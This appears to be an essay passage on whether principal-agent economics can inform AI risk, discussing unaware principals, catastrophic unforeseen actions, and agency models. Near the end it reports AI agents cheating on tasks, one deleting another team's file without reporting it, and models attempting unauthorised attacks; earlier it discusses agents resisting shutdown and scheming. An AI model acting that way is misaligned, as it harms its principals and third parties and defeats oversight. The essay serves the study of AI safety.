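The commenter who described an AI system's motivation as its "contract" thought Armstrong was mistaken to imagine legal documents. The system would have reason to preserve its motivation, and in that sense the contract enforces itself. The commenter saw two complications. An AI system might agree to change its preferences as part of a bargain, or it might try to become smarter by rewriting a program that its makers don't fully understand. One author agreed that enforceability is not a decisive objection to using agency models and would not be a problem by default.

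This view makes the contract easier to enforce only by making it much harder to draft. If training has produced an influence-seeking system, the system will adhere firmly to terms nobody intended to write.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the law's other ways of controlling agents will work well on AI. Bonuses and profit-sharing rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. They also address an agent's motivation, but the problem with an AI agent is often incompetence. Monitoring is expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and relying heavily on human supervisors defeats the purpose of using AI. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults. Ending the relationship may be disruptive if the agent does important work, or difficult if it can resist being shut down. Fines, prison and a bad reputation won't deter a system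 that doesn't value money, freedom or other people's opinion.

Developers might one day be able to build AI agents that do care about these things, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Such an agent would also have a motive to save its rents. An AI system that cares about nothing a court could take away is hard to punish, but it also has less reason to accumulate wealth.

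## Smarter agents and actions nobody foresaw

The answer to Hanson that works for Christiano's story doesn't work for the older story that Carlier and Davidson associate with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That answer relies on the worst losses coming after the agent has been paid, but in the older story the worst losses come while the agent is doing its job.

Ben Garfinkel calls these risks "accidents". In this scenario, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person or other system. Researchers give it a goal that turns out to be too simple, and it pursues that goal in a way that goes against what they meant. In the extreme case, this could derail civilisation.

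In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson accept that this story implies very high agency rents, because delegating the task leaves the principal much worse off. They use "rent" loosely, to mean everything the principal loses. If a machine ruins the atmosphere to reach its target, most of the loss is agency failure rather than rent in the strict sense, because the machine doesn't gain what people lose. On either definition, the modest losses in economists' models seem to conflict much more directly with this story than with Christiano's.

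### Why standard models leave accidents out

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Hanson's blog that standard models can't represent an AI system that makes people worse off. These models assume a rational principal, who can always decline to delegate and so never expects to lose by delegating. Suppose the investor in the fund-manager example could earn 50 without a manager. The investor will hire one only if they expect to earn more than 50 after wages. An individual gamble may still go badly, but on average the investor gets at least 50, however clever the manager is.

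This guarantee fails if the principal doesn't know what the agent might do. In most agency models, the principal knows everything the agent could do in carrying out the task. In the accident story, the principal is unaware of a catastrophic action. People may wrongly believe that the system can't take it, or fail to see that it would satisfy the goal they set. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the standard models rule out this danger by assumption and so provide no evidence against it.

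The microeconomist Daniel Garrett explained to Carlier and Davidson how an agency model would represent a hypothetical AI system for controlling the climate. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide emissions and believes the only way to do this is to capture and store the carbon. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has unknowingly offered a reward for killing everyone. Garrett thought economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against treating economists' work as evidence that they can't happen.

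Carlier and Davidson slightly misremembered the example from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In Russell's version, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

### How likely the unforeseen action has to be

In the fund-manager example, the investor keeps 80 after paying the manager. Suppose the manager might instead take an action that meets the target equally well but does the investor 1,000 of harm. If the chance of this is *p*, hiring the manager is better than earning 50 alone only while

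80 − 1,000*p* > 50,

which means that *p* must be below 0.03. An investor who has never thought of the harmful action will hire the manager whatever *p* is. If *p* is really 0.1, the investor can expect to lose 20 instead of gaining 80.

A smarter manager might double what the investor keeps, from 80 to 160, but also be more likely to discover the harmful action. The investor is better off only if *p* rises by less than 8 percentage points. In this example, Hanson's view that a child ruler would do better with more capable advisers implies that the rise would be smaller than 8 points. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would expect a larger one. An agency model can show whether to hire the manager for any given value of *p*, but that value has to be estimated some other way.

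In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest that it may be more realistic for principals to suspect that something catastrophic could happen and delegate anyway. This could be rational if other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose the investor bears only 100 of the 1,000 in harm. Hiring is now worthwhile for the investor until *p* reaches 0.3. At *p* = 0.2, the investor expects 60, more than the 50 available otherwise, while everyone else expects to lose 180. Carlier and Davidson suspect that economic models would confirm that principals take such risks when competition is fierce enough, for example in wartime. They regard this as a problem for public economics, which studies harm to third parties, rather than for agency theory.

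### Models of unaware principals

Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists would learn much by adding unawareness to agency models, because they expected the results to follow too directly from the assumptions. In one model they describe, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-run results by reducing the employer's future benefit. Predictably, the worker does so and the employer suffers. They also noted that people disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model has to assume an answer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks simple terms in a system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions. If he built a superintelligent system this way, we couldn't use an agency model to check whether the terms covered everything. Nobody knows what actions such a system would have available, so any list would be speculative.

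Hanson objected in the comments that unawareness is common in real delegation. If economists were failing to explain many real agency problems because their models left it out, they would have good reason to include it. He thought Carlier and Davidson had only two options. They could argue that unawareness of an AI's actions is very different in type or scale from ordinary unawareness, or they could accept that models of unawareness would be a real contribution, which would give their side a mild burden to produce some. One of the two answered that the economists they had consulted thought such models taught little, but conceded that a larger group might have disagreed more. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow quite directly from the assumptions, and that economists still find the model useful.

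The author also accepted that the accident story requires unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the story. But a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to unawareness on that scale.

Models of unaware principals have since produced non-obvious results. Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, study a principal who can't use payments and instead lists the actions the agent may take. The agent knows of more actions than the principal does and can choose which to reveal before the principal writes the list. One of their applications is a firm whose procurement manager knows the market better than senior management.

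Suppose the manager's preferred purchase for a job costs somewhere between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, and the firm would always rather spend 20 less. Only the manager learns what each job needs. Under their formulas, a firm that knew every product would allow any purchase up to 60. If the firm knows none of the mid-priced products, the manager does best by hiding everything priced between about 43 and 77 and revealing the rest. The firm then allows purchases up to 43 and also the product at 77, because otherwise the manager would buy something much too cheap for the biggest jobs. The manager can now buy that product, although a firm that knew every product would have banned it.

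Auster and Pavoni measure each side's loss by the squared distance between the actual purchase and the one that side would have preferred. On this measure, hiding the middle of the range cuts the manager's average loss by about two-thirds and raises the firm's by about a quarter. They also checked the prediction against data in a companion study, which surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors reported smaller menus of products, which they perceived as more extreme.

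The firm's loss in this example stays below half of what it would lose by picking one product for every job. Shah's guarantee still holds because the firm understands every product it allows, and the manager can't buy anything else. A firm that listed only forbidden products would have no such protection, since the manager could keep quiet about an unlisted product and then buy it.

To avoid Russell's disaster, someone might therefore give an AI system a list of permitted actions instead of a list of prohibitions. Carlier and Davidson considered delegation models of this kind, which they compared to "boxing" (confining) an AI system. They thought these models wouldn't help because the models assume that the confinement works. Auster and Pavoni's model is also limited because it assumes that the principal fully understands any action the agent reveals. In Russell's example, people could have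 approved the catalyst by name without knowing what it would do to the oxygen.

In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2020) found a different pattern of selective disclosure. In their model, a principal buys from a supplier without having thought of every level the supplier's costs could take. Every supplier wants to mention the overlooked costs if the principal has missed only some high ones, but the supplier never reveals all of them if the principal has missed only some low ones. A homeowner would hear about everything that could make a renovation more expensive, but not about everything that could make it cheaper.

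These results count against the claim that unawareness models can teach us little. Even *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao 2008), which Carlier and Davidson had found, concluded that becoming aware of more actions isn't always valuable. But the newer models deal with what a knowledgeable agent will disclose, and their principals lose some money or get a worse product. To study a catastrophe, an economist would still have to put the catastrophic action into the model and assume that the principal had missed it. Carlier and Davidson's other two objections therefore still stand. Bergemann and colleagues go further in one respect. Their designer doesn't know what an AI agent wants or which actions it can take, but does know the full range of actions that any agent might have.

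### Principals less capable than their agents

Carlier and Davidson thought the most serious general difficulty was that economists rarely model a principal who is less capable than the agent. By their account, they searched extensively, including by asking several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's. In one of these, by Zhao, either the principal or the agent can be unaware.

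Hanson had told Christiano that such models do exist and don't show huge additional rents. When Wei Dai asked which ones, Hanson gave a Google Scholar search for "principal agent" and, when pressed, a narrower search and three papers. Wei Dai reported that in all three, either only the agent had limited rationality or both sides were equally limited. Wei Dai had also searched the five reviews cited in Hanson's original post and found none. Hanson may have had other models in mind, but without references his claim is weak evidence.

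The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that economists could model principals with limited rationality but mostly haven't, because of the questions they ask. They often want to know how a sophisticated firm exploits an ordinary customer's mistakes, and in those models the customer is the agent. If he is right, the shortage of models with less capable principals isn't evidence about how such principals would fare.

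A LessWrong moderator who selected the post for the site's curated list had one complaint, that Carlier and Davidson didn't describe how they had searched for papers. Much of their argument depends on papers not existing, and readers could neither repeat the search nor see what it might have missed. The complaint was justified, because the search did miss relevant work. In July 2020, Francetich and Schipper listed two papers from 2019 in which the agent is aware of more than the principal, an earlier version of Auster and Pavoni's and one by Lei and Zhao. Carlier and Davidson had found only two such papers, and one of those was Zhao's from 2008, so they must have missed at least one of the 2019 papers. They were still right that such models are rare. Auster and Pavoni also write that in most work on contracts and unawareness, the principal is aware of more than the agent.

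Christiano thought existing models might cover more of this gap than they appear to. He argued that economists would usually represent a smarter agent as one with more information, including facts the principal could in principle have worked out. Hanson answered that only some information causes trouble, such as what the agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that smarter agents needn't have much more of that. Even if Christiano is right, models of this kind can't represent accidents. A principal who only lacks information still knows the possibilities and how likely each one is, so Shah's guarantee applies.

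### Whether results carry over to AI

Carlier and Davidson also call agency models "brittle", meaning that small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the conclusions. In the fund-manager example, the rent is 20 if nobody can fine the manager and zero if the manager can pay 20 up front. Because results depend so much on the details of the task, Carlier and Davidson don't expect a general answer to how large AI rents will be.

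Hanson wrote that thousands of critics have used this criticism to dismiss economic theory, saying that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them, and that they could say the same of any theory in any field. A commenter disagreed that the criticism applies equally to every field, because physicists can send a probe to a planet millions of miles away, while getting practical results from economics is largely guesswork. One of the authors said they weren't rejecting economic theory, only denying that models of other situations tell us much about this one.

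Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions is no reason to discard a theory. He could add that he relied on a pattern across many models, which is more reliable than any single result. But nearly all those models assume that the principal knows which actions the agent can take, so their agreement isn't evidence about what happens when the principal doesn't. Sensitivity to assumptions is also a problem for anyone who wants to use an agency model as evidence *for* an AI catastrophe.

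*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is much more optimistic about borrowing from economics. It argues that when a supervising AI agent divides a job among other AI agents, researchers should treat the system as a principal-agent problem whenever the agents have private information and conflicting goals. The supervisor can't see everything the other agents have read, can't interpret the numbers that determine their behaviour, and may not see their reasoning. The paper treats scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals, as something economists already know how to describe. Economists would recommend closer monitoring where the principal can't see what an agent does, and better screening where it can't tell what kind of agent it has.

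This contradicts Carlier and Davidson less than it first seems to. The supervisor in their paper knows that the other agents might lie or underperform, and only has trouble telling whether they have. It may also be about as capable as they are. Agency theory was built for this sort of problem, and its remedies may well help. They are less useful against an action that nobody has thought to monitor or screen for.

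### Capability and misconduct in today's AI

Hanson's remark that smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents was about people, but there is now some evidence about AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

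GPT-6.2 Astra is at the bottom of this range, so greater capability does not seem to be enough to make an agent cheat more. But these models also differ in who trained them and how. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the developer's methods matter a lot.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, and that how often they tried showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to training. It also warns that a more capable model could do more damage, or be harder to catch, while cheating equally often. Some comparisons go against Hanson. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026),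 that model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

As AISI's warning implies, a low rate of misconduct can still produce a high expected loss. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs and does 1,000 units of harm each time causes its principal an average loss of 8 units per run. One that cheats in 62.8% of runs but does only 10 units of harm each time causes an average loss of about 6.3.

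None of these tests isolates the effect of intelligence, because Gray Swan and AISI both compared finished models that differ in many ways besides capability. A better test of Hanson's "all else equal" claim would compare models of different capability under the same training, tasks and monitoring, and measure how often they misbehave and how much harm they do. Even that would miss any harmful action the testers hadn't thought to look for.
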